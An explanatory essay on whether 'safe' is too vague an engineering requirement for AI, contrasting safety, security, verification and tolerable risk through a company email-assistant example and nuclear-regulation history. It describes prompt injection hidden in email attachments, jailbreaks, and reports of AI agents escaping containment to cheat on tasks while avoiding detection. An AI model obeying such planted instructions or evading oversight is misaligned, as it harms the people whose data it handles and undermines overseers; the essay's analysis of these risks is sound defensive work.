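# Whether "safe" is too vague a word for AI engineering, and whether verifiable security properties can replace it

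## What "safe", "secure" and "verified" mean

"AI safety" means both a research field and its goal, which is to prevent harm from AI systems such as chatbots, driving software and automated assistants. One side of a long-running dispute argues that the word "safe" cannot guide engineering because it gives engineers nothing definite to build or test against. They want to replace it with specific, checkable properties. The other side answers that such properties miss much of what matters.

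Both sides can start from the premise that safety belongs to a whole system. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, the software engineer Jeffrey Snover argues that an AI model is a component, like a hard disk, so it can't be safe or unsafe by itself, and that engineers need measured failure rates for it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on the lessons of past disasters, also places safety in the whole arrangement of people, organisations and machines, but concludes that showing a component meets its specification establishes very little without a context of use. Part of the disagreement comes from people using the same few words in different senses.

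### Harm, risk and safety

The usual reference for the engineering vocabulary is *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote it for people who draft technical standards. They confirmed this edition in July 2025, so its definitions still stand. The definitions build on one another, and a bicycle can illustrate them all.

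*Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, such as a cyclist's broken wrist, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as brake pads that grip badly in the wet. *Risk* is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In this example, the probability depends on how often the cyclist rides in the rain, how often the brakes slip when she does, and whether she can still steer onto the verge. *Tolerable risk* is the level of risk that a society accepts in a given context, based on its current values. *Safety* is freedom from risk that is not tolerable.

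So people will still sometimes fall off a safe bicycle. A bicycle can also stop being safe without changing. ISO/IEC ask for a review of the tolerable level of risk when new technology or knowledge makes a lower risk affordable, so once better brakes are cheap, people may no longer accept the old ones. The maker also has to consider what the definitions call "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that readily predictable human behaviour can bring about, such as carrying a friend on the luggage rack.

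Designers identify a product's likely users, intended use and foreseeable misuse. They then list the hazards at each stage of its life and estimate the risk from each hazard. If a risk is higher than the tolerable level, they make a change and repeat the process. Changes to the design take priority over guards and protective devices, and information for the user comes last because people may not follow it.

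*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) applies this definition to AI almost unchanged, as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. The larger change is to the meaning of "harm", which Habli wants to include discrimination, misinformation, privacy violations and threats to democratic institutions, as well as the physical damage that safety engineers have traditionally dealt with. A leaked salary list, for example, is hard to call harm on a strict reading of Guide 51, because it doesn't injure anyone's health or physically damage anything.

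Not everyone who thinks about system safety defines it by tolerable risk. *Unsafe at any AUC* defines a safety claim as a claim that the system will avoid losses in every foreseen state of itself and its surroundings. The goal is to eliminate loss rather than keep its probability below a tolerable level. Some writing on AI still uses the Guide 51 definition, including *The Conscience Fallacy* (November 2026), a paper on what AI developers and laws call safety.

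### Security, and what it takes to check a claim

Security means protecting a system, and anything valuable in it, against deliberate attack. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, break the problem into an asset, an adversary who wants to get at it, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. A bicycle's brakes are for safety and its lock is for security, because a thief, unlike rain, looks for the weak point. *The Conscience Fallacy* adds that safety and security are judged by different standards. Society decides what risk is tolerable for safety, whereas a system's owner writes the policy that its security must enforce.

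Chinese engineers use one word, *anquan*, for both "safe" and "secure". *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) points out that readers must therefore work out from the context whether an objection to an *anquan* claim concerns failing parts or attackers.

A *threat model* is a statement of an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025, *What Is AI Safety?*). In the bicycle lock example, the thief wants to ride away, does not know the code, carries no tools, and has time to try a hundred codes before somebody comes. A *security property*, such as "no wrong code opens the lock", is a precise statement about a system's behaviour that must hold whatever an attacker within the threat model does.

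A *specification* is a written statement of what a system must or must not do, precise enough to check, such as "the lock opens at its own four-digit code and at no other". Two kinds of checking then apply, and their names are easy to confuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, uses two questions to distinguish them.

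*Verification* means showing that a system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?"). For a bicycle's combination lock, a tester could dial all 10,000 codes, which takes about five and a half hours at two seconds a code, and confirm that exactly one opens it. *Validation* means showing that the specification captures what people need ("did I build the right system?"). The lock can meet its specification in full and still fail to protect the bicycle, because a thief can leave the front wheel locked to the railing and take the rest.

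Verification requires a specification to check against. David Manheim (2023), in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, illustrates this with a metal rod. A rod may be rated for a certain load, over a certain time, within a range of temperatures. Testers can check each figure, and the same rod may pass for one application and fail for another. A claim that a system is "verified" is therefore incomplete unless it names the specification.

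*Guarantee* is the strongest of these terms. It means a property that someone has shown to hold, by proof or with a stated probability, under stated assumptions. Suppose the owner picked the code at random and the lock gives no hint when a digit is right. A thief with time to try a hundred different codes then succeeds with probability 100/10,000, or one in a hundred. If the owner used a year of birth instead, the arithmetic is still correct, but the guarantee no longer holds because the code was not picked at random.

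*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for securing AI systems, presents formal verification, which is verification by mathematical proof, as highly promising. It describes the guarantees as holding "under all possible conditions", which means only all the conditions that the proof's assumptions allow.

### Four things people call "AI safety"

Few people who work on AI keep to one of these definitions. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) finds that "safety" has many definitions within AI, which vary by community. It treats the confusion as a practical danger because the methods that AI researchers borrow from safety engineering assume the engineers' definition. The word has at least four meanings in current use.

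The first is the prevention of accidents. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, is the classic statement of this use. It discusses machine learning systems that cause unintended damage, for instance through side effects of pursuing a badly chosen goal, and treats protection against attackers as a closely related but separate field. Lin and colleagues want to keep the two separate, and define AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or the conditions of use.

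Official usage is wider and includes preventing misuse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its glossary defines a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". If a model works exactly as its developer designed it and helps a criminal write convincing scam messages, it has a safety problem under this definition, but not under the one Lin and colleagues propose, which excludes harm that somebody intended.

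The official wording also differs from Guide 51 in that "unlikely to cause harm" refers only to probability, while the engineering definition combines probability with severity and compares the result with what society will tolerate. The same glossary defines "security" narrowly, as resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code, so the term does not cover a scammer who simply asks a chatbot for help and gets it.

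People who build datasets for testing chatbots often use "safety" in a more modest sense, to mean that the system does not produce offensive or dangerous text. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) calls this content safety, and includes under it hateful, harassing, sexually explicit and extremist material, misinformation, and content related to self-harm. The paper separates content safety from tests of whether a user can trick a model into producing what it has learned to refuse, and separates both from tests of whether a model with access to tools can be led into fraud or leaks of private data. A well-made Kiswahili test set labelled "safety", for example, may not cover hateful content at all, so it would be wrong to conclude from it that "Kiswahili safety" had been evaluated.

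In its most extreme sense, AI safety means preventing people from losing control of AI systems, which could lead to harms as severe as human extinction. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio (2026) warned of an unprecedented threat from uncontrolled AI, citing AI agents that had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks while trying to avoid detection. He filed the speech under "AI safety" on his website.

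In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, David Krueger, a founding research director at the British government's AI institute, writes that people worried about extinction adopted the phrase "AI safety" around 2015. He says they chose it partly because it was broad enough to include keeping self-driving cars from crashing, which made their own concern look more respectable. In his view, the phrase has since become shorthand for extinction risk again, although it still covers other things.

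Harding and Kirk-Giannini would keep all four uses under one name. They count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Someone could accept this definition of the field and still not know what to test before switching on a particular system.

### An assistant that reads the company's email

A company might give an AI assistant access to its email. The assistant reads incoming messages, opens attachments and can send replies and new messages. It is an AI agent as Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues define the term, meaning a system that can plan, carry out a task over several steps and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. When a customer writes at midnight to ask about a late delivery, the assistant looks up the earlier correspondence, reads the attached invoice and replies.

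Before turning on the assistant, the office manager asks, with good reason, whether it is safe. It might confuse two customers with similar names and send one the other's contract. An employee might use it to write fraudulent payment requests in a colleague's style. It might answer a rude complaint rudely. It might also do something nobody asked for because that helps it finish a task, and carry on after someone has told it to stop.

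The assistant also reads email from anyone outside the company who knows an address there. A stranger can put a sentence into an attachment, perhaps in white letters on a white page, telling the assistant to forward the last ten invoices to another address. If the assistant treats that text as an instruction, the stranger has carried out a *prompt injection*. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues list defences against prompt injection among the research priorities for AI agents, and they count worries about reliability and security among the main obstacles to the adoption of agents.

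A vendor who has tested the assistant thoroughly for abusive language could honestly tell the manager that it is safe. For systems that contain AI, *Not All Anquan Is the Same* suggests that it is better to ask which claim someone is making, within which system boundary, against which class of risk, and on what evidence. The vendor's answer would then be a claim about the wording of replies, backed by a set of tests, and the manager would know that it didn't cover the invoices.

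### Two readings of the proposal

The proposal to put verifiable properties in the place of "safe" has a strong and a weak reading.

*Full replacement* is the view that everything worth saying with "safe" can be restated as verifiable properties. The manager's question would become a list of properties, one of which might be that the assistant never sends an attachment outside the company unless an employee has approved that attachment and that recipient. One reader who replied to Manheim said that either an informal, common-sense definition remains somewhere underneath the standards, or someone works out how to formalise literally everything. The reader had not given up on the second option, which full replacement would require, but added that "we aren't there yet".

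*Partial replacement* is the view that verifiable properties should replace "safe" where people can write them, and that the word remains useful elsewhere. ISO/IEC's advice to writers of standards, to replace the word "wherever possible" with an indication of the objective, is compatible with this view. So is the argument in *AI Security Priorities* that securing only the aspects of a system that people can define formally would already substantially reduce the ways an AI agent could exploit it. On this view too, the manager would get her list, with the same entry about attachments, and she would also get a safety judgement about whatever the list leaves out.

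## Why "safe" alone is a poor engineering requirement

The office manager wants a safe email assistant, but a vendor can't build one from that instruction. Critics of the word "safe" argue that an engineering requirement must let somebody tell whether a system passes or fails. They say "safe" does this only once somebody has named the hazard, the use and the tolerable level of risk. People who call AI systems safe often name none of these, so the critics conclude that such claims can't guide design.

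### The argument applied to the assistant

Suppose the manager writes "the assistant must be safe" into the contract. In its second month, the assistant sends one customer's price list to another customer with a similar name. The vendor points out that the assistant has misdirected only one of its 40,000 messages, which is better than the staff ever managed. The manager thinks one is too many. Both positions are consistent with the contract, because it doesn't specify how many misdirected messages "safe" allows.

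A better clause might allow at most one misdirected message in 10,000 and describe the acceptance test. An assistant that misdirected one message in 10,000 would have about a 5% chance (0.9999^30,000) of getting through 30,000 test messages without an error. A clean run of that length would therefore be good evidence that the true rate is lower, provided that the test messages resemble the real ones. The manager might still be upset about the price list, but her complaint would then be about a limit she had set herself.

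Requirements don't always need numbers. A building contract can require a finish "to the architect's satisfaction", and the architect then decides whether it passes by looking at it. But the builder has to guess in advance what the architect will accept, and a vendor required to deliver a "safe" AI system has the same problem.

The word "safe" can rule out extreme cases before anybody has named a hazard, a use and a tolerable risk, so the critics go slightly too far when they say it can't separate pass from fail until then. If the assistant posted the whole mailbox on a public website, nobody would need a risk threshold to call it unsafe. But the word doesn't help with the decisions that engineers spend their time on, such as whether to hold every attachment for a minute so that an employee can stop it. That delay makes leaks less likely but annoys customers, and the vendor needs a tolerable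 level of risk to decide whether it is worth having.

Engineers have routine methods for finding specific hazards. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes one called HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which analysts check each thing a system does against prompts such as "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than". For the assistant's outgoing mail, "omission" might turn up a complaint that never gets an answer, "commission" a discount that nobody approved, "too much" a reply to the entire customer list, and "other than" the wrong invoice. The search began with the manager's wish for a safe assistant, but each hazard it finds can be stated without the word "safe", and a vendor can design against it.

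AI developers do name some hazards. McDermid and colleagues examined the safety frameworks that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published by the end of 2024. DeepMind listed autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the acceleration of AI research as areas of danger, and OpenAI's list included persuasion. The frameworks contained much less about where and how people would use the models. The vendor who tested the assistant for abusive language also named a hazard, and its engineers could use the results to improve the wording of replies. A claim of this kind guides design for the hazard it names, but it doesn't help the manager with anything else.

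### Advice from safety engineers

Safety engineers have made part of this criticism themselves. Clause 4 of ISO/IEC Guide 51 warns that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, although every product carries some risk. The guide therefore advises against using "safe" and "safety" as descriptive adjectives when they add no useful information. It recommends naming the objective instead, so a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet" and a "safe floor-covering" becomes a "slip resistant floor-covering".

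"Slip resistant" is a much more useful description of a floor covering than "safe" because it names the hazard. A laboratory can wet the floor, drag a weighted shoe sole across it and measure the grip, though somebody still has to decide how much grip is enough. "Slip resistant" also covers less than "safe". A slip-resistant floor can still give off poisonous smoke in a fire, and a buyer who had asked for a safe floor would then have better grounds for complaint than one who had asked for a slip-resistant floor.

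Changing "safety helmet" to "protective helmet" helps less, since "protective" is no easier to test than "safety". The change may stop buyers from expecting the helmet to prevent every injury, which is useful even without a test. The clause is therefore as much about misleading labels as about engineering. ISO/IEC still use "safety" to name the goal, including in the guide's title.

### Four complaints about one word

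People who call "safe" too vague often have some other fault in mind, and precise wording doesn't cure every fault equally well.

Strictly speaking, a word is *vague* when it has no sharp boundary. An assistant that sends every second message to the wrong recipient is plainly unsafe, and one that misdirects one message in ten billion is plainly safe in that respect, but nobody can say at what rate an assistant becomes safe. A precise requirement removes this vagueness. If a contract sets the limit at one in 10,000, an assistant that misdirects one in 9,999 fails. The exact cutoff is arbitrary, as it is with a speed limit, but engineers are used to that.

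A word is *ambiguous* when it has several meanings, as when the vendor used "safe" to cover bad language and the manager used it to cover invoices. A definition fixes this too, unless it relies on another ambiguous word. The engineering definition of safety relies on "risk", which the manager might use for an unwanted event, such as a leaked invoice, and the vendor for a probability, such as one in 10,000. Hansson, in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, observes that the major kinds of technological risk analysis all use one formal model, which combines objective probabilities with objective measures of value. He questions the common assumption that this is the only sense of "risk" anyone needs. The vendor and the manager could therefore still misunderstand each other if the contract said "low-risk" instead of "safe".

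Some critics object that what counts as "safe" depends on context. McDermid and colleagues describe a humanoid robot that might work in a care home or a factory. In the care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can use. In the factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they start work and switch it back on from a distance. Precise wording helps if the writer knows how the system will be used. A vendor can write one requirement for an assistant in a flower shop and a stricter one for the same assistant in a divorce lawyer's office, but the company that trained the underlying model may not know about either use.

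Finally, whether something is judged safe depends on *values*, because it depends on what people will tolerate. ISO/IEC also include cost effectiveness, and the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, among the factors that help determine the level of risk that counts as tolerable. People still have to choose that level, though better wording can record their choice so that everyone can see it and object to it.

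*An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Solomon and Nelson, 1982) describes how a Los Angeles reporter tested two-litre soft-drink bottles. He drove a few dozen over potholes and round sharp bends at high speed, and none broke. He dropped a few dozen from a helicopter 100 feet above asphalt, and one broke. Then he put a bottle under a baby elephant's foot, and it broke. The results are precise enough and anyone could repeat the tests, but no further measurement of bottles would determine whether a bottle should have to survive the helicopter drop.

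### The charge of "safety revisionism"

For AI, who should decide what is tolerable has become a political question. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI developers have been deciding it for themselves. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, and are mainly concerned with military uses of AI. They accuse developers of "safety revisionism", which is redefining terms from safety engineering in ways that make developers appear to meet standards they haven't met.

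Khlaaf and Myers West's main example is the word "safety", which AI developers often use to mean alignment (steering a system towards the goals people intend) or keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. They object that these meanings concern what a system is trying to do, or what somebody might use it for. A safety engineer starts with a stated task and asks what could go wrong while the system does it.

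"Red-teaming" has changed meaning in a similar way. In computer security it means staging a realistic attack on an organisation to see whether its staff detect it and respond. In AI it has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, which the developer then trains it to avoid. Khlaaf and Myers West think the closest engineering term is stress testing, where testers try unusual inputs to find unknown ways a system can fail. They complain that AI red-teaming lacks the context needed to judge whether an output is a hazard.

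They make the same complaint about "safety case", the engineers' term for a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An engineer uses a safety case to show that the system meets an existing target, but they say Google DeepMind used the term for something that produces the target.

They illustrate a target with the safety integrity levels that engineers use for protective functions, such as an emergency shut-off. At level 1, the function may fail between one in ten and one in 100 of the times it is needed. At level 4, it may fail between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. They contrast this with claims that a model won't "cause large-scale catastrophe", which include no number and no definition of catastrophe.

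Khlaaf and Myers West expect two kinds of damage. Military officials responsible for managing risk may approve a system because it is described in familiar terms, even though it wouldn't pass the usual tests. Politicians may come to think of safety as an obstacle. In a speech in February 2025, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and called for reliable power plants instead. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that safety engineering helps make power plants reliable.

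The complaint about missing numbers is well founded and applies well beyond military systems. The complaint about stolen words is harder to assess. McDermid and colleagues, who are also safety engineers, read the same DeepMind framework more generously. They noticed that it aimed to keep "incidents" below a set number, which is alarming if an incident is an attack with a biological weapon, since even one is too many. They suggested that an incident could instead mean that a safeguard had been triggered. A target would then make sense, because several safeguards would have to fail before anybody came to harm. On this reading, DeepMind used the engineers' term loosely but didn't make it meaningless, and on either reading the loose definition is poor evidence of a motive.

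Khlaaf and Myers West also dismiss worries about AI systems acting against their developers' wishes as speculative. That is harder to defend now than it was in 2025, after the escapes from containment that Bengio described to the UN Security Council. Such worries also fit within safety engineering. McDermid and colleagues explain that engineers used to concentrate on failures and assume that a system working as intended was safe, but the spread of autonomous machines has led them to assess the intended function as well. A modern hazard analysis should include an assistant that deletes a customer's complaint because that is the quickest way to clear the inbox, even though no part of the assistant is broken.

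### Starr's thresholds

As an example of how to determine tolerable risk properly, Khlaaf and Myers West cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and became a pioneer of risk analysis. Starr distinguished between two ways of valuing harm. Suppose one accident disables one person for a year and another disables 365 people for a day. Both cause 365 days of disability, so a society that values harm by the total treats them as equal, but one that gives more weight to what happens to each individual considers the first worse. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr thought that democracies use a mixture of both, and that technologists in a democracy should measure the risks and let others decide which are acceptable.

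In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Starr (1981) suggested an upper bound of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or one in 10,000, which he considered equivalent to the everyday risks that people normally accept. He suggested that designers aim for a much lower figure, 10⁻⁸. The gap left a margin for error, since engineers can only estimate a power plant's risk from its design.

The lower figure is inconsistent, because Khlaaf and Myers West equate 10⁻⁸ with 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but a million multiplied by 10⁻⁸ is 0.01. They seem to have repeated an earlier error. The abstract of Starr's paper gives the same mismatched pair, as does *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an official history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in August 2025. Solomon and Nelson, who reviewed Starr's proposal for the RAND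 Corporation a year after it appeared, took the target to be 10⁻⁸, which is a factor of 10,000 below the upper bound. If 0.1 per million were right, the factor would be 1,000.

The mistake survived for 44 years, so a number is of little use unless somebody checks it. Still, anyone can find the mistake by multiplying the two figures, whereas "nuclear power must be safe" contains nothing comparable to check.

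Precise numbers didn't produce agreement either. Solomon and Nelson assessed about 90 proposed safety criteria for nuclear power. The proposed limits on how often a reactor core might melt ranged from about five in ten million to about five in a thousand per year of operation. Estimates for the reactors then running were between four and eight in 10,000, so the same reactors were safe enough by some criteria and too dangerous by others. Solomon and Nelson found that criteria orders of magnitude apart could have equally plausible justifications. They also doubted that Starr's gap was useful, because a factor of 10,000 might cancel the benefit of having a number.

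American regulators licensed nuclear reactors for decades under a vague safety standard before they added numerical goals. According to the NRC's history, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of public health and safety, but Congress did not define the phrase. Regulators relied on cautious assumptions and several layers of defence. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, an advisory committee urged the NRC to consider numerical goals. The Commission held two workshops with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, published a proposal for comment in 1982 and adopted a version for a trial in 1983.

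The trial version kept the broad goal that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health, and attached a number to it. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of sudden death from all other accidents. If other accidents killed 500 people in every million each year, reactor accidents could add at most half a death per million each year near the plant. When the Commission first proposed such figures, it wanted them to aid professional judgement, not replace it. It also left sabotage out of the goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk.

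This history partly supports Khlaaf and Myers West. The people who proposed the numbers included engineers with an interest in the outcome, although a public body made the final decision after a long and open argument. Starr worked at the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the electricity industry, and according to the NRC's history, his approach relied heavily on the industry's economic self-interest in safety. An AI developer that proposes a threshold is doing what Starr did. The objection is stronger when no public body exists to accept or reject the number.

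### A rod with no standard

Without a set standard, it is unclear what anyone can claim about a system's safety. Manheim argues that a system with no standard to fail can't be called safe, or even partly safe. He says a developer who releases an AI model should state what people can safely use it for, show that it has passed a relevant standard for that use, and tell people not to use it for anything else. Otherwise, he considers the model unsafe.

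One reader objected using Manheim's own example of a metal rod. A rod in a car might meet the safety standard for that part. The reader expected most people to say that the same car with the same rod would be exactly as safe if nobody had written the standard. Fitting the rod without a standard would be foolish of the person who did it, but the rod would be just as strong.

The objection is correct, and Manheim more or less accepted it. He replied that his main point had been about people's claims and confidence about safety, and that he hadn't made this clear enough. Publishing a standard changes what the vendor can honestly tell the manager about the email assistant, but not the messages the assistant sends. Before the standard exists, the accurate description of the assistant is "not shown to be safe", which is different from "unsafe" but almost as good a reason not to switch it on.

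Another reader agreed with Manheim but said that many machine learning enthusiasts avoid specifications and rely instead on statistics, or on a collection of examples that stands in for "I know it when I see it". Manheim blamed the habits of academic research, where people try something new to see whether it can be done. He thought this was fine for discovery but not enough for safety.

### Whether a model can be safe

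Manheim's complaint was about models, but some critics, including Snover, think "safe" is the wrong kind of word for a model. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about AI safety are meaningless unless they specify a context.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The message may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to open a file. The harm is in the file, which the model writing the message never processes. To make the model refuse every phishing email, the developer would have to make it refuse to write emails. They therefore want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work equally well whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

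Disinformation works in much the same way. Research has found that true but misleading social media posts did 50 times as much as false ones to increase reluctance to get vaccinated. A model that never wrote anything false could still accurately summarise real news stories for somebody who planned to use them to mislead people.

They make exceptions for some outputs. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them, and they put memorised copyrighted text in the same category. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the subject consented. They still think it reasonable for developers to make a model refuse all nude images. That refusal blocks some harmless requests, but users lose much less than they would if the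 model refused to write emails. A rule built into a model can therefore make sense when the output is harmful in every context, or when users lose little from a blanket refusal.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. The claim also depends on the model having little context, and the company's email assistant has a good deal. If an employee asks for a payment request in a colleague's style, with a bank account number that has never appeared before, the assistant may have enough information to identify the request as suspicious. It has that information because the company connected it to the mailbox, so the example still fits the claim that safety depends on how people deploy a model. A determined fraudster can also take the request to another model that has no information about the company.

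The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to improve safety by changing the model, and sometimes by changing the system around it or the conditions of use. He thought blanket statements excluding either approach were unhelpful. This is sensible, but whether changing a model can improve safety is a slightly different question from whether a model is safe by itself. Better brake pads make a bicycle safer, and we can fit them without deciding whether a brake pad on a shelf is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written that training models to refuse harmful requests wasn't useless. They and O'Keefe still disagree about how often the model is the best place to intervene, and that will vary from one harm to another.

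Some facts about a model do hold across almost every use. A third reader of Manheim's essay agreed that only applications can be unsafe, but credited the testers of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, with showing that the model was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways inside any system that wasn't already dangerous by itself. The reader compared this to a carmaker showing that the car's entertainment system would never steer the car off a cliff. That is true of the entertainment system in any car, and the reader hoped that some standard required it.

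McDermid and colleagues offer the most practical way to combine the two views. They call the assessment of a general-purpose model "upstream" safety and the assessment of a system in its actual use "downstream" safety. Car engineers have tried something similar to upstream assessment by analysing a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that could drive each wheel separately, drive only the rear axle, or be used in several other arrangements. Working through every possible arrangement was harder than analysing one real design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

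Upstream work is still valuable because some failures are hard to contain once they start. McDermid and colleagues compare the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, to an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. Engineers treat such an event as a special category of risk because it can affect so many other parts. A model's ability to acquire resources and run copies of itself is harder to classify. McDermid and colleagues note that this ability could contribute to many kinds of harm, but that the copies might also make pictures of cats or search for signs of cancer, so a downstream engineer couldn't assess the risk without knowing the application. This is the weakest point of the downstream view, because if a system can choose its own next task, engineers may learn the application too late.

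Upstream researchers and downstream engineers can divide the work of assessing most other failures. The researchers have found that models often do worse in conditions that differ from their training. An engineer then asks specific questions, such as whether a self-driving car trained in France will recognise German road signs from far enough away.

The same division of work helps in interpreting alarming test results. When McDermid and colleagues wrote, attempts to trick models into giving forbidden answers were succeeding in tens of per cent of cases, while safety engineers often aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours or operations. McDermid and colleagues point out that whether this gap matters depends on how the model is used. Suppose tests show that the assistant's model obeys instructions hidden in attachments one time in ten. If the assistant can send mail by itself,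 a stranger who sends ten such attachments can expect to get the invoices once. If it can only write drafts, the same failure leaves an employee with a strange draft to delete.

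## Whether "secure" is more precise than "safe"

A stranger who plans ahead can succeed with more than one attachment in ten by trying different hidden instructions until one works, then reusing it every time. "Secure" describes systems that withstand people like him, and it is the obvious candidate to replace "safe". The British government has already made this change in the name of its AI institute. An engineer who reads "secure" at least knows to expect an opponent, but a requirement has to be more specific.

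### A checksum and a secret key

For Lin and colleagues, AI safety concerns unintended harm, while AI security is a system's resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A secure system preserves confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters anything without permission) and availability (the system keeps working for the people who need it). Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference between safety and security with a message sent over a network.

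Alice sends Bob the message "pay the florist 100 euros" over a noisy line. She also sends a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. Bob applies the rule to the message he receives and compares the result with the checksum he receives. A 32-bit checksum has 2³² possible values, so a message scrambled at random by noise will match the checksum about once in 4.3 billion cases. Even if Alice sent a message every second and the noise ruined all of them, Bob could expect to wait about 136 years before he accepted a bad one.

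Then Eve gets control of the line. She changes "the florist" to "Eve", uses the public rule to compute a new checksum for the message, and replaces the old one. Bob's comparison now always succeeds, so the chance of missing a change has risen from one in 4.3 billion to certainty, although the checksum works as it did before.

Alice can instead use a message authentication code, which she computes from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob have. Without the key, Eve has to guess the code for her altered message. If the code is 32 bits long, like the checksum, each guess has a one in 4.3 billion chance of being right. The checksum gives the same odds for accidental errors, but the authentication code gives them for deliberate tampering too.

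The guarantee holds only if the key stays secret, nobody knows a shortcut for computing the code without the key, and Bob limits the number of guesses. At a thousand guesses a second, Eve could try every possible code in 50 days, so engineers usually choose longer codes. The code also doesn't stop Eve from recording a genuine payment message and sending it again. Bob would verify the code successfully both times and pay the florist twice.

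### From the average to the worst case

Unlike random noise, an attacker looks for the message that will fool the recipient. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) describes safety and security as different mathematical problems. In many safety problems, an engineer tries to minimize average harm under fairly stable conditions, while in security the engineer plays a game against an opponent who picks the most harmful move available.

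Let L(s, x) be the harm that results when system s receives input x. The two problems are then:

- Safety: choose s to minimise the average of L(s, x), where x comes from the ordinary run of inputs.
- Security: choose s to minimise the largest value of L(s, a), where a is any action in the attacker's set A.

Suppose the email assistant obeys a hidden instruction only if it contains one peculiar wording, which appears by accident in one email in a million. If the assistant reads 20,000 emails a month, the company can expect an accident about once every four years. An acceptance test with 30,000 ordinary messages would have a 97% chance of not including the wording. But a stranger who discovers the wording can use it to get the invoices whenever he likes.

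The set A is the threat model in mathematical form, and whether a system passes depends heavily on what people put in it. No system passes if A contains everything, because an attacker who has bribed the office manager already has the invoices, while almost any system passes if A contains only misspelt scam emails. The "worst case" is therefore only the worst of the attacks that somebody thought to include. It also changes over time, since attackers study each new defence and look for a way round it.

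Separating the two problems helps settle some arguments about chatbots. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but people soon find *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to comply anyway. Some critics conclude that the training was useless. Qi and colleagues reply that it reduces accidental harm, such as abusive answers to ordinary users, even though it fails against a determined attacker.

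Other critics made the opposite complaint, that jailbreaks didn't matter because the resulting bomb recipes were too naive to work. Qi and colleagues answer that refusal is a property the system should have, so breaking it is a security failure even if the recipe is useless. This makes the property easier to test, because the tester doesn't need to find out whether the recipe works. But the test doesn't measure how much harm a failure would do, which is a large part of what the manager meant by asking whether the assistant was safe.

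### Where the two fields overlap

Qi and colleagues also distinguish the fields by the direction of the harm. Safety work tries to prevent a system from harming the world around it, and security work protects the system from malicious outsiders. Security is often a precondition of safety. For example, someone who hijacks a self-driving car can crash it. Safety problems can also weaken security. Lin and colleagues note that an overly trusting system is easier to manipulate. They also describe conflicts between the two goals, for example when a developer makes a model's workings more transparent so that people can find mistakes, which also helps attackers find weaknesses.

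Sorting problems by intention and sorting them by direction can give different results. One example is the employee who asks the assistant for a fraudulent payment request in a colleague's style and gets it. Lin and colleagues don't count intended harm as a safety problem, but the fraud hardly fits their definition of security either, because the employee hasn't attacked the assistant's data, algorithms or operations. Sorted by direction, the fraud is a safety problem, because the harm goes outwards from the assistant. An assistant that resists every attack on itself could still be very useful for committing fraud.

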